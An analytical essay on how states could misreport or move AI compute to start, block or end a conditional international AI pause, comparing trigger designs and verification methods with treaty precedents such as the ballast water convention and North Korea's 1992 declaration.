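# How states could manipulate the trigger of a conditional AI pause, and which trigger designs resist it

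## What the trigger is and who gains from manipulating it

A conditional AI pause is an agreement between states to halt specified frontier AI training, meaning the training of the most capable general-purpose models. It binds its signatories only once a stated condition, the trigger, is met. The trigger might be that twenty states have joined, or that the states that have joined hold four-fifths of the world's compute, the capacity of the specialised chips that companies use to train and run AI. A signatory is a state that has formally bound itself to pause when the trigger is met, which in treaty law means ratifying the agreement, not just signing it. A non-signatory has not bound itself and may keep training.

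No conditional AI pause is in force in December 2026. The trigger for one would depend on how many chips states own, where those chips are, and which states sign, all of which states report themselves and partly control. A state that wants the pause to begin sooner, later, or never can try to change or misreport them.

### Why a state would pause only if others do

A state that pauses bears the losses alone but shares the safety benefit with everyone, including rivals that keep training. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, guessed that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. They thought a US–Chinese pause without enforcement elsewhere would probably last a couple of years before the next contender caught up. These are rough estimates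 from researchers who favour a halt, but even if the exact figures are wrong, neither government would want to pause first.

A minimum-participation clause is a standard way to make treaty commitments conditional on other states joining. The IPCC's *International Climate Change Agreements*, from the UN's climate science panel, describes it as an article under which the agreement binds no country until enough countries, and sometimes particular countries, have ratified it. A promise to pause if others do achieves little while each state waits for another to go first. The clause puts these promises into one text with one starting date, so a state can commit early without the risk of pausing alone.

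Suppose the world has 100 units of compute, all with equal performance. State A holds 50, B holds 20, C holds 12 and D holds 10. Twenty small states hold 0.4 each, 8 in all. Coverage is the share of the world's compute that signatories hold, and the pause starts when coverage reaches 80%.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that a state loses 1 for each unit it pauses, while every state gains 0.7 from the reduced danger. A state that pauses *x* units, in a pause covering *S* units in total, ends up with 0.7*S* − *x*. If A pauses alone, it gets 35 − 50 = −15. No state gains by pausing alone, because it loses 1 and gains only 0.7 per unit. If A, B and C pause together, they cover 82 units and each gains 57.4. After subtracting their losses, A is ahead by 7.4, B by 37.4 and C by 45.4. The 80% trigger lets A commit to the joint pause without risking having to pause alone.

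The clause also makes some signatures matter far more than others. According to the IPCC, a country that joins when the count is still two or more short takes on no burden and has no effect, while the country that supplies the last missing ratification brings the obligations into force for everybody. A state is pivotal if its signature decides whether the trigger can hold. In the example, A is always pivotal because the rest of the world holds only 50 units. B is nearly always pivotal because, without it, every other state would have to sign to reach exactly 80. C and D can substitute for each other, since A and B already have 70 and either C or D is enough to reach 80. The twenty small states together cannot replace them, as they would bring coverage only to 78.

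C and D therefore each hope the other will sign. C gets 45.4 if it completes the trio, but 56 if it stays out and D signs. D faces much the same choice, so both may wait.

In principle the clause should keep C and D from holding out, since there is no pause unless one of them joins. But that works only if the threat to do nothing is credible, and the IPCC concludes from the economic literature that in the vast majority of cases it is not. It isn't credible in the example either. If A, B and all the small states have signed and coverage is stuck at 78, A would still gain 4.6 by pausing. The signatories would be tempted to lower the threshold, and C and D know it. The IPCC adds that environmental agreements usually end up with more parties than their minimum, so the clause may work better as a way to coordinate than as a reason to join.

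Carraro, Marchiori and Oreffice (2009), in *Endogenous minimum participation in international environmental treaties*, are more favourable to minimum participation clauses. They modelled treaty-making as a three-stage game in which the minimum is an outcome. In the model, a partial coalition forms and a binding minimum holds it together. This would explain why states still accept such clauses when they know they will be tempted to free-ride.

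Neither work is about AI. A government that stops training frontier models might hand its neighbour a strategic lead, whereas one that stops burning coal does not. This difference probably makes "no pause below 80%" a more believable threat than its climate equivalent, but also gives states more to gain by holding out.

### The types of trigger

Four kinds of condition cover most of what a drafter might write.

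| Trigger | The pause starts when | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Head-count | a set number of states have signed | any 12 of the 24 states |
| Share | coverage reaches a set percentage | signatories hold at least 80% |
| Named-state | every state on a list has signed | A and B have both signed |
| Ceiling | compute outside the agreement is below a set amount | non-signatories hold fewer than 20 units |

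A head-count trigger is the easiest to check, but it ignores compute, so all twelve signatures could come from small states. A named-state trigger also avoids measurement, but it gives every state on the list a veto. The share and ceiling triggers are almost identical while the world total stays at 100 units, but they diverge as it grows. If everyone's compute doubles, an 80% share trigger allows 40 units outside the pause, while the ceiling still allows fewer than 20. This difference matters if, as Scher and colleagues argue, danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips and not only from their proportion. But a ceiling gets harder to satisfy every year that chip production rises.

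Any of the four can be one-time or continuing. With a one-time trigger, the parties test the condition once, and the pause then stays in force whatever happens to the count. With a continuing trigger, the pause lapses for everyone if the condition stops being met. This protects signatories from being bound by a pause that too few others still observe, but it also gives anyone who wants the pause to end a second chance to attack the count.

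### What the public drafts contain

Several treaty drafts are public, and their activation clauses are thin.

The Treaty on the Prohibition of Dangerous Artificial Intelligence, a 2023 draft by Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, is the one with an explicit number. It would ban AI systems trained with more than a set number of floating-point operations (individual arithmetic steps), starting at 10^24. It would enter into force 60 days after the second state ratifies, and bind each later state 30 days after that state ratifies. This is a head-count trigger that any two states could meet, including two of the small states in the example with only 0.8 units between them. It is also one-time, because nothing in the clause suspends the treaty if the count later falls. A large holder that ratified early would have almost no protection against pausing while its rivals trained, which is what a minimum-participation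 clause is meant to prevent.

Scher and colleagues wrote a much longer draft with the same 10^24 limit on new training runs. Its closing articles, on revision, duration and withdrawal, mention the agreement's entry into force but set no condition for it. Other parts of the draft imply that the United States and China would both have to join. The two countries make up the initial Executive Council, each with a veto, and Scher and colleagues write in the commentary that no agreement would be viable unless both were parties. A lawyer drafting the missing clause would probably write a named-state trigger listing those two countries. It is unclear whether other states would also have to join before the limits took effect.

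*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) calls its proposal a conditional treaty, but uses the term in a different sense. Developers above a compute threshold would have to submit to audits, and if the AI safety institutes (government bodies that test advanced models) judged a model's risk unacceptable, the states would have to ensure that its development paused. The paper doesn't specify how many states must join, only that they would need to include the US and China.

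A pause can be conditional on participation, meaning who has joined and what they hold, or on assessed danger, meaning what evaluators find in a model. A treaty can use both tests in sequence, with participation bringing the text into force and a finding of danger then stopping a particular piece of work. Scher and colleagues' agreement does this on a small scale, since its technical body could halt an otherwise permitted training run that showed worrying capabilities. Manipulating a danger test would mean tampering with evaluations, which Scholefield and colleagues describe as an immature science, and the safeguards would differ from those for a count of states or chips.

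### Where governments and companies stand

Outside the drafts, the condition "only if others do" appears mostly in statements by people at AI companies. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, says that each company and country faces intense competitive pressure not to slow down unilaterally. It asks the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing AI development, but does not ask for a pause now. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, that the signers he had talked to wanted the option to pause rather than a pause now.

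In a passage in Constellation Research's *My internal monologue reading Anthropic's big idea posts*, Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, similarly favoured having the option to slow or temporarily pause AI development. It warned that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it let the least cautious developers catch up.

Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since made a more specific, three-step proposal in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). The first step, which Anthropic committed to on its own, is to give outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. The second needs coordination among companies in democratic countries, with government support, and the third needs coordination with authoritarian governments, as far as that is possible and verifiable. He added that pacing does not mean halting training. In November, he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part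 2* (Amodei, 2026) that stopping or pausing is "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first, but he still argued for slowing down. His support for slowing down is conditional, and it is not an offer to join a conditional pause.

Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX responded favourably to the September essay, according to *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026). *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* (White) reported mixed reactions from policymakers. The closest thing to progress between governments that Amodei could cite was a US–Chinese hotline for reporting AI incidents.

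AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that the US should start with domestic rules, without waiting for rivals, and expand them into international coordination later, partly because less capable American models would slow China down too. If that is right, a leader loses less by moving first than the arithmetic above suggests, and depends less on a trigger.

None of these statements specifies a threshold, a date or a way to tell whether the condition has been met, and company executives cannot ratify an agreement. The statements show that "only if others do" reasoning is common among the people who would have to stop, but not that any government has accepted a trigger.

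### Who gains from a false count

The first case is a lagging state, D, which holds 10 units of compute, a tenth of the world's total. If A, B and C pause and D stays out, D receives 57.4 in reduced danger and gives up nothing, against 54.4 if it joins them. D would also hold 10 of the 18 units still free to train, a strategic gain that the invented payoffs leave out. D therefore wants the others to start the pause early and without it, and it gains if coverage looks higher than it is. The strength of this temptation depends on how outsiders are treated. Scher and colleagues would deny non-parties AI chips and allow escalating action against those that pursue superintelligence. Under such terms, staying out might be a bad choice.

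A leading state may have the opposite interest. Whether A wants the pause depends on how much it fears the technology, which only A knows. With a benefit of 0.7 per unit, A gains 7.4 from pausing alongside B and C, but with a benefit of 0.5 it loses 9. If A stands to lose and refuses to sign, everyone will see that it blocked the pause. It does better to sign, take the credit, and hope that coverage stays at 79%, too low to trigger the pause. Anthropic's essay on AI leadership in 2028 shows what a leading state could lose by pausing, since it describes the democracies' lead in compute as an advantage not to squander. Leading companies that call for restraint already face similar suspicion. Karpf welcomes much of Amodei's argument but points out that Amodei's firm is currently winning the race.

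A signatory may also want the pause to start and then want to get out of it. If B joins A and C but secretly keeps training on its 20 units, it ends up with 43.4 instead of 37.4, because its rivals are still bound. It might hide chips or move them to a state outside the agreement. It might also withdraw, which the Miotti and Wasil draft allows on six months' notice. Scher and colleagues require twelve months' notice, during which the departing state would have to give up its large chip clusters or disable them permanently. They concede that barriers to exit are hard to make work, citing North Korea, which left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and continued its weapons programme under sanctions. Under a continuing trigger, B could try a quieter way out by pushing measured coverage below 80%, which would end the pause for everyone without B having broken or renounced the agreement.

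Even a state that sincerely wants the pause has a reason to round its own figure up when coverage is stuck at 78.

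## How far each false number or move shifts the trigger

A signatory that overstates its own compute raises coverage only slightly. In the running example, with coverage at 78%, the signatories would have to invent 10 units of compute to reach 80%. State C, which has not signed, could close the same gap by hiding 2.5 units.

### The coverage formula

Let *S* be the compute that signatories hold and *N* the compute that non-signatories hold. Then

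coverage = *S* / (*S* + *N*)

When signatories hold most of the compute, an error in a non-signatory's figure shifts coverage more than an equal error in a signatory's. Coverage is *S*/(*S* + *N*), where *S* is signatories' compute and *N* is non-signatories', so an error in *S* changes both the top and the bottom of the fraction and partly cancels out. One extra unit of *S* raises coverage by about *N*/(*S* + *N*)², while one extra unit of *N* lowers it by about *S*/(*S* + *N*)². The second effect is *S*/*N* times as large as the first, which is four times as large at 80% coverage and nine times at 90%.

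Those rates are exact only for tiny errors. But whoever judges the trigger needs to know only whether coverage has reached the threshold. For a threshold *q*, it has if

(1 − *q*)*S* − *qN* ≥ 0

and this test is exact for errors of any size. The left-hand side, the margin, is the number of units by which signatories' holdings exceed the required share of the world total. At an 80% threshold, each signatory unit adds 0.2 to the margin and each non-signatory unit subtracts 0.8. Moving a unit from a signatory to a non-signatory lowers the margin by a full 1, because the signatories' 0.2 disappears and the non-signatories' 0.8 comes on top.

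The lever changes with the threshold. Suppose the world has 100 units and the signatories are 2 units short.

| Threshold | Effect of one non-signatory unit, relative to one signatory unit | Non-signatory units to hide | Signatory units to invent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 0.5 | 5.7 | 3.1 |
| 55% | 1.2 | 3.6 | 4.4 |
| 80% | 4 | 2.5 | 10 |
| 90% | 9 | 2.2 | 20 |

States have used both of the lower thresholds. To enter into force, the Ballast Water Management Convention, a shipping treaty, needed parties with 35% of the world's merchant tonnage. Article 21 of the Paris Agreement, which Lewik reproduces, required at least 55 parties with an estimated 55% of global emissions. Below 50%, unlike above it, a signatory's figure matters more than an outsider's.

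A conditional AI pause would probably need a much higher threshold than either treaty, for the strategic reasons already given. Raising it from 80% to 90% doubles the amount that signatories would have to invent, but slightly reduces the amount an outsider would have to hide. A high threshold therefore protects well against signatories inflating their figures, but almost not at all against outsiders understating theirs.

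### Starting the pause from outside

Suppose A, B and the twenty small states have signed. They hold 78 units and the non-signatories, C and D, hold 22, so the margin is −2. If C hides 2.5 of its 12 units, the apparent world total falls to 97.5, and 78/97.5 is exactly 80%. Overstating a signatory's total would take 10 false units to reach the same percentage (88/110).

C gains from the lie. Under the invented payoffs used earlier, each paused unit subtracts 1 from its owner's payoff and adds 0.7 to every state's. C gets 54.6 if it stays out of a pause covering 78 units. If it signed honestly, the pause would cover 90 units and C would get 51. A gets 4.6 from the pause that C has started by fraud, 13 from one that C joins, and nothing if there is no pause. A therefore has a reason to press C to sign. But if A doubts that C ever will, it also has a reason not to check C's figure too closely.

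C might be able to hide 2.5 units without concealing a data centre, by submitting a three-month-old figure while every other state submits a current one. World compute capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, according to *AI chips*, a dataset from the research institute Epoch AI. If C's holdings grew at that pace, it had about 9.5 units three months ago, so the old figure would understate its compute by just enough to start the pause. C could plausibly call this a clerical delay.

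The further coverage is from the threshold, the more outsiders must hide to reach it. With only A and B signed, coverage is 70%, and the remaining states would have to hide 12.5 of their 30 units. The IPCC points out that most signatures change nothing until the count is nearly complete, and the same applies to false numbers.

### Blocking the pause, or ending it

Suppose that A, B and C have signed. They hold 82 of the 100 units, a margin of +2 over the 80% threshold, so the pause should start. If A signed to get credit for it but wants no pause, it can hide more than 10 units of its own compute. Hiding exactly 10 would leave coverage at 72/90, which is still 80%. A can also make D seem more than 2.5 units larger, since 82/102.5 is also 80%.

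A's own figure is less safe than the fourfold difference suggests, because A has a lot of compute to misreport. Ten units is a fifth of its holdings, about the same proportion that C had to hide in the other case. Exaggerating D by a quarter is still probably easier, because A would only have to publish an intelligence estimate rather than conceal chips.

Moving compute can shift the trigger with an even smaller change. Under a continuing trigger, moving just over 2 units (about 4% of A's holdings) from A to D lowers coverage below 80% and ends the pause for everyone, even if every declaration is truthful.

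The example's thin margin is plausible. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that since 2022, 72% of AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. If current holdings match those shares, a pause that only these two countries joined would have 82% coverage. A single AI company can also hold more than 2% of world compute. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates, with wide uncertainty, that the compute smuggled into China by the end of 2025 was roughly 3% of the world's stock, and compares this to the holdings of xAI, a leading American laboratory, at the time. If China stayed out of a pause and official records still placed smuggled chips in a signatory's territory, each of those chips would distort the margin as much as one secretly moved from a signatory to a non-signatory. Three units of them would make a true 78% appear to be 81%.

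A continuing trigger can also fail without tampering. If A, B and C stopped adding chips while the outsiders' compute grew 2.6-fold a year, the outsiders would go from 18 units to 20.5 in about seven weeks, enough to end the pause. If both sides grew at the same rate, coverage would not change. By this measure, a pause that stops training but lets signatories keep buying chips would be more stable than one that stops both.

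### Who gains from which error

A signatory that hides a unit of compute delays the pause, because the unit would have counted as restrained and leaving it out lowers coverage. If a non-signatory hides a unit, the pause starts sooner, because leaving out unrestrained compute raises coverage.

In the table, the amounts for an earlier start assume that A, B and the small states have signed (78%). The amounts for a later start or an early end assume that A, B and C have signed (82%).

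| Who misreports or moves what | Effect on the pause | Units needed | Who gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-signatory understates itself | Earlier | 2.5 | An outsider that wants its rivals bound, such as C or D |
| Non-signatory overstates itself | Later | More than 2.5 | An outsider that wants no pause at all |
| Signatory overstates itself | Earlier | 10 | A signatory that wants the pause and is just short |
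| Signatory understates itself | Later | More than 10 | A signatory that joined for the credit, such as A |
| Signatory exaggerates a non-signatory | Later | More than 2.5 | A reluctant signatory, such as A |
| Signatory plays down a non-signatory | Earlier | 2.5 | A signatory that wants the pause and is just short |
| Non-signatory exaggerates a signatory | Earlier | 10 | An outsider that wants its rivals bound |
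| Non-signatory plays down a signatory | Later | More than 10 | An outsider that wants no pause at all |
| Signatory moves compute to a non-signatory | Later, or ends it | More than 2 | A signatory that wants out, and the state that receives the chips |

A share trigger discourages one kind of cheating. Suppose B wants the pause to start but also wants to keep training in secret. With A, B and C signed, B can hide 10 of its 20 units and coverage will still be 80%. If it hides all 20, coverage falls to 62/80, or 77.5%, and the pause doesn't start. B therefore has some reason to declare most of its compute, at least until the start date of a one-time trigger. Outsiders like D have no such reason, because hiding chips both conceals their strength and hastens a pause on their rivals.

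### A real count that came down to the margin

The ballast water treaty shows how small an error can change whether a trigger appears to be met. The treaty, which regulates the water ships carry for stability, needed ratification by 30 states with 35% of world shipping tonnage to enter into force. By late November 2015, 47 states had ratified. Tonnage data released that December suggested that they might have passed 35% by a very small margin, according to *Entry into force still unconfirmed* (2015), a notice from the International Maritime Organization, the UN's shipping agency. Seatrade Maritime News (2015) cited industry sources who said the difference could be as low as 0.02% to 0.03%.

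Some of the data was unverified, and since June some parties had gained tonnage while others had lost it. The agency's Secretary-General asked for a complete check. IMO's *Insufficient tonnage to trigger entry into force despite recent ratifications* then put the parties' share at no more than 34.56%, and ECO Magazine reported a final verified figure of 34.35%. The first count was wrong by about two-thirds of a percentage point, which was enough to make it look as if the trigger might have been met. By the formula above, meeting it would have required the parties to gain tonnage equal to about 1% of the world total, or the non-parties to lose about 1.9% of that total.

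None of these accounts alleges that a state falsified its fleet figures. But the agency had compiled the December figures to calculate what each member owed it, partly from fleet figures that members supplied. A state might want to report a smaller fleet to owe less, regardless of its position on ballast water. Those who report compute to governments for taxes or export licences could have similar reasons to misstate it.

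The unverified count would have brought the convention into force on 24 November 2016. The 35% condition was not met until Finland acceded, which moved the date to 8 September 2017 (*IMO's BWM Convention to Enter Into Force on 8 September 2017*, 2016). The error could have led shipowners to fit treatment equipment nine months early. If an AI pause were triggered in error, a state could stop training while its rivals continued.

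### The same tests on other triggers

Under the 20-unit ceiling trigger, signatories' figures don't count, so A can hide 10 units or 40 without delaying the pause. Outsiders' figures matter slightly more than before. If A, B and the small states have signed, C can trigger the pause by hiding just over 2 units instead of 2.5. If A, B and C have signed, A can block the pause by making D seem 2 units larger or by moving 2 units to D.

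The ceiling also removes B's reason to declare its compute. B could hide all 20 of its units and the pause would still start, so B could then train on them in secret. A drafter who chooses a ceiling to prevent signatories from distorting the count would therefore need another way to make them declare all their compute.

A treaty can also limit distortion by fixing the figures in advance. The Paris Agreement did this for total global emissions, using the latest amount that parties had communicated by the date they adopted the text. If a compute treaty fixes the world total at 100 units but still accepts current figures from signatories, C's concealment no longer helps, but signatories at 78 need to invent only 2 units instead of 10, because their claims no longer raise the total. If the treaty fixes every state's figure as well, later lies and moves have no effect on the count. But states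 would then have an incentive to lie before adoption, and the figures would soon be badly out of date in a market that grows 2.6-fold a year.

False compute figures have no effect on a head-count trigger. If the treaty needs 15 of the 24 states, 15 small states with 6 units between them can start the pause, and the other 94 units can still be used for training. If A had signed early and 14 small states were the other signatories, the pause would cover 55.6 units, and A would lose 11.1 under the invented payoffs.

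Economists have often studied head counts in models where this problem cannot arise. *The Making of International Environmental Agreements* (2005), for example, finds that ratification thresholds can sustain agreements of many different sizes, but it assumes identical countries. Twelve of 24 identical countries would hold half the world's compute, so a head count would amount to a share trigger. When one state holds 50 units and another 0.4, a head count is a poor measure of the share of compute.

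### What the arithmetic leaves out

The calculations so far assume that all chips perform equally, but real chips differ. Whether the trigger counts chips or measures their computing power can matter more than any lie considered here. China has about 18% of the world's AI chips but about 10% of the computing power, according to 何 (2026), in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, a Taiwanese news report on Epoch AI's data. If every state except China signed, coverage would be about 90% by computing power and 82% by number of chips. An 85% trigger would therefore start the pause only if it measured computing power.

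*Article II*, the definitions section of a draft AI treaty, adds up the processing performance of individual chips, so that sixteen of Nvidia's H100s come to 15,840 trillion operations per second. This is much better than counting chips, but it leaves out memory and the links between chips, which also affect how much useful work they do. Epoch AI built an index that includes both and found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, against 2.6-fold for raw compute. States with newer hardware would have a larger share under such an index, so each government would have a preferred unit.

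Not all compute is used to train frontier models. Epoch AI notes that much of the world's AI compute is not used by the top laboratories. A signatory whose chips mostly serve customers adds as much to coverage as one whose chips train new models, but gives up far less when the pause begins.

The count also omits software progress. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, points out that a cap on training compute would not by itself halt AI development, because algorithms and training data would keep improving. If better software doubled what outsiders could do with each chip, their 18 units would do the work of 36 of today's, but coverage would still be 82% and outsiders would still be under a ceiling of 20 units.

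The length of the pause also matters. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two rivals that both pause while their stocks of compute keep growing. If the one behind secretly resumed training on the first day, it would take 12 months to catch up with the paused leader. If it resumed after a year, it would take 8.6 months, and after two years only 5.7. The inputs are illustrative, including an assumption that compute doubles every six months, but the catch-up time shrinks for any positive growth in research capacity. This happens even if neither state's share of compute changes, so a trigger could show the same coverage throughout the pause while the protection that coverage provides declines.

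Gan also found that a follower with as much compute as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12. This suggests that the distribution of outsiders' compute matters. Eighteen units held by one non-signatory are probably more dangerous than eighteen spread across twenty-one non-signatories, but coverage is 82% in both cases.

Finally, several states may misreport at once, in which case their errors add up in the margin. With A, B and the small states signed, suppose that C and D each hide 1 unit and B overstates its own compute by 2. No state has changed its figure by more than a tenth, yet coverage rises from 78% to exactly 80%. The formula doesn't cover how states would respond to the lies they expect from each other. If A expects D to understate its compute, A has an excuse to mark up D's figure, which gives D a reason to understate it further. D could lose by declaring honestly,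 because A would mark up the true figure too.

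## Checking what states declare about their own compute

A treaty body that has to decide whether coverage has reached 80% will probably start from states' declarations, their formal reports of the compute they hold. A state can understate its holdings by leaving out a site, leaving out chips that its companies acquired illegally, classing AI chips as ordinary hardware, or giving a data centre a later starting date than the true one. A declaration can also be wrong by mistake, because governments often don't know what private companies have bought.

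No organization currently checks what states declare about their own compute. A sensible order would be to agree on what states must count, compare their figures with chip makers' sales, look for undeclared sites, and then send inspectors. Inspection comes last because it costs the most and needs the most consent.

### What states should count

States need a common unit to declare their compute. Epoch AI uses the H100-equivalent, which is a chip's peak speed at 8-bit arithmetic divided by that of one Nvidia H100. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* puts the world's AI chips at more than 15 million H100-equivalents.

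States also need a rule for weaker chips. If only chips above some performance threshold count, manufacturers will design chips that fall just below it. Nvidia developed the H20 to comply with American export controls, and by Epoch AI's count, China imported H20s equivalent to about 220,000 H100s before the United States restricted them too. Adding up the performance of all chips at a site would be safer.

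The draft by Scher and colleagues prohibits groups of chips above 16 H100-equivalents, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored facilities. The same threshold could serve as the lower limit for declarations. A small laboratory could then ignore the treaty, but hiding 1% of the world's AI chips in groups of 16 H100-equivalents would take more than 9,000 separate locations.

Since an old figure like C's can start the pause, every state should report its compute as of the same date and count chips from delivery, not from the day a data centre opens. The drafters shouldn't announce the reporting date long in advance, because states could use the time to move chips out of reach, as the Soviet Union did with tanks before signing the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe.

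### Comparing declarations with chip sales

Few companies make advanced AI chips, so their sales records can show how many were sold without relying on reports from the buyers' governments. Epoch AI already estimates this number from public information. It splits Nvidia's quarterly AI hardware revenue by chip model, divides by estimated prices, and compares the result with Nvidia's disclosure that it had shipped 4 million Hopper and 3 million Blackwell chips, its two recent generations, through October 2025. A treaty body with access to delivery records could count the chips without estimating prices.

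If makers have sold 7 million chips, owners have scrapped 100,000 and states declare 6.7 million, then 200,000 are missing. To find out which state has them, the treaty body needs to know who bought each chip and where it went next.

Plan A, a US–Chinese deal that AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends, would create those records. Under the rules listed in *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, an essay defending the plan, chip factories, buyers and data centres would register and accept inspections, and owners would need government permission to resell chips. Each chip would appear in the records of its maker, its owner and the data centre that houses it. To hide a chip, a state would have to falsify or suppress all three records.

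Without such records, even one company's chips can be hard to count. Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents Nvidia chips to Chinese customers, reportedly imported at least 136,000 of them between 2023 and November 2025. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) recounts that Nvidia audited the company in late 2025 and found only about 86,000. Nvidia later said it had identified substantially all of the chips after visiting more warehouses, but did not say how many were there. Nvidia had also told US officials that it visited eight data centre operators, but two of them said they did not have Megaspeed's servers. Megaspeed denies smuggling. A year after the audit, nobody outside the companies can tell whether the other 50,000 or so chips left the region or sat in storage. A declaration should therefore cover warehouses as well as working data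 centres.

Customs data can point to a gap without anyone's cooperation. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The mismatch is consistent with smuggling, but customs offices also classify goods differently, and not every server is an AI server. In *Covert Compute*, Kondi (2026) combined Southeast Asian trade data with Chinese government records and company ownership records, and identified three routes by which restricted Nvidia chips probably reach Chinese users. This kind of work can help a treaty body decide where to look, but it is much less useful for putting a number in the coverage formula.

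### Looking for sites nobody declared

AI chips need a lot of electricity. The chips in Epoch AI's world total would draw more than 10 gigawatts, or roughly two-thirds of a kilowatt per H100-equivalent before cooling and other overheads. At that average, an undeclared site with 100,000 H100-equivalents would need about 67 megawatts, and less with the newest chips. Grid connections, substations and cooling equipment on that scale are hard to hide from satellites or the power company.

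Power figures can also show that a buyer could not be using what it bought. Grunewald describes a Bangkok firm that reportedly received at least $2.5 billion worth of servers. The servers would have needed over 100 megawatts, and Thailand's data centres have a few hundred megawatts in total. If Thailand declared that the servers were operating there, an inspector would have reason to ask whether they really were.

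Public information alone is not enough to check what states declare. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) collected data on more than 500 systems worldwide and estimated that these were only 10–20% of the total. Most of the rest were probably not secret, but nobody had published enough about them. Scher and colleagues would add intelligence agencies, domestic police, mandatory reporting, whistleblowers and challenge inspections, in which inspectors demand access to a place the state has not declared. Much of this is ordinary law enforcement within signatory states, but espionage outside them.

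### Inspecting the declared sites

Inspections need no new technology. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that inspectors could begin immediately by visiting data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras to make sure the chips stay there. They could also question staff and examine equipment by hand, as AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* suggests. Visits should come with little or no warning. Allen's *Written Testimony* to a US House committee cites reporting that chip smugglers who knew a visit was coming deceived the inspectors.

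These visits test a declaration's correctness: whether the declared sites are as the state described them. Inspectors don't have to see every site. If a share *f* of the declared sites is false, a site picked at random is accurate with probability 1 − *f*, and *n* such picks are all accurate with probability (1 − *f*)ⁿ. The chance of finding at least one false site is therefore

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

If 5% of a state's site declarations are false, 45 random inspections have about a 90% chance of finding at least one false declaration, because the chance of missing them all is 0.95^45, or about 0.10. If false declarations are rarer, the same chance of detection requires many more inspections.

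| Share of declared sites that are false | Random inspections for a 90% chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 20% | 11 |
| 10% | 22 |
| 5% | 45 |
| 2% | 114 |
| 1% | 230 |

The formula overstates the number of visits needed when a state has few sites, because inspectors would not visit the same place twice. If a state declares 60 sites and 3 are false, 32 visits give a 90% chance of finding at least one of them. But the formula also assumes that inspectors always recognise a false site when they visit it. If they recognise only half, the formula gives 91 visits instead of 45.

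A bigger weakness is that the trigger depends on compute, while the formula counts sites. Suppose the state makes a false declaration about one of its 60 sites, and that site holds a fifth of its compute. Inspectors visiting 32 sites at random would have only a 53% chance of finding it. They should instead visit every large site and a sample of the small ones. They should judge a site's size by its power connection or building, because the state may have understated its compute.

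Even careful audits leave some error. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that AI companies log every job their chips run and publish audited totals by type of work. They argue that extra safeguards could limit the error to about 6%, even if companies tried to cheat. Their proposal covers how companies use compute, not how much a state owns, and a count of hardware might be more accurate. But an error of 6% is large enough to matter for a share trigger. In the running example, with A, B and the small states signed, true coverage is 78%. If signatories overstated their compute by 6% and outsiders understated theirs by 6%, declared coverage would be 80.0%.

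These probabilities apply only to declared sites. Inspectors draw their sample from the declared list, so they would never pick an undeclared site, even if they visited every site on the list. To block the pause, A has to hide just over 10 units. It could put them all on one undeclared campus, and inspectors would still find that its other sites matched the declaration.

### Finding what is missing: North Korea in 1992

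Nuclear inspectors have struggled for decades to tell whether a state's declaration is complete. North Korea gave its first declaration to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, in May 1992. In it, North Korea reported separating about 90 grams of plutonium from damaged fuel rods in a single operation in 1990.

Inspectors took samples at North Korea's declared reprocessing plant at Yongbyon. One form of plutonium decays into americium at a known rate, and reprocessing removes the americium, so the amount in a sample shows when the plutonium was last separated. The samples pointed to several reprocessing operations between 1989 and 1991. The plutonium that North Korea presented also did not match the waste that should have come from the same fuel, so there had to be more plutonium and more waste somewhere else.

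American satellite images showed two undeclared sites nearby that appeared to hold nuclear waste. The IAEA asked to inspect them in February 1993. North Korea refused and announced the following month that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The agency had established that the declaration was incomplete but could not tell whether the missing plutonium came to grams or kilograms.

At Yongbyon, North Korea's nuclear site, the IAEA's best tool was analysing residue to date past plutonium work. Inspectors of compute couldn't do the same, because chips leave no such residue, and a truck can take them away. The closest substitute is to check whether a state's records are consistent. A data centre that declares 100,000 chips can supply at most 72 million chip-hours in a 30-day month, so if its job logs add up to 80 million, it has been using undeclared chips. A careful state could evade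 this check by keeping a hidden site's logs separate. But most states have to buy their AI chips from a handful of foreign suppliers, whereas North Korea made its own plutonium, so sales records give inspectors a better starting point than anything the IAEA had there.

South Africa is the more encouraging case. It joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991 after dismantling its nuclear weapons, and gave inspectors access to years of operating records from its enrichment plants. After about two years' work, the IAEA reported no sign that the declared inventory was incomplete. Inspectors could reach that conclusion because the government cooperated. In 1997 the IAEA's board approved a model agreement, the Additional Protocol, that gives inspectors wider access to information and places, but it binds only states that accept it.

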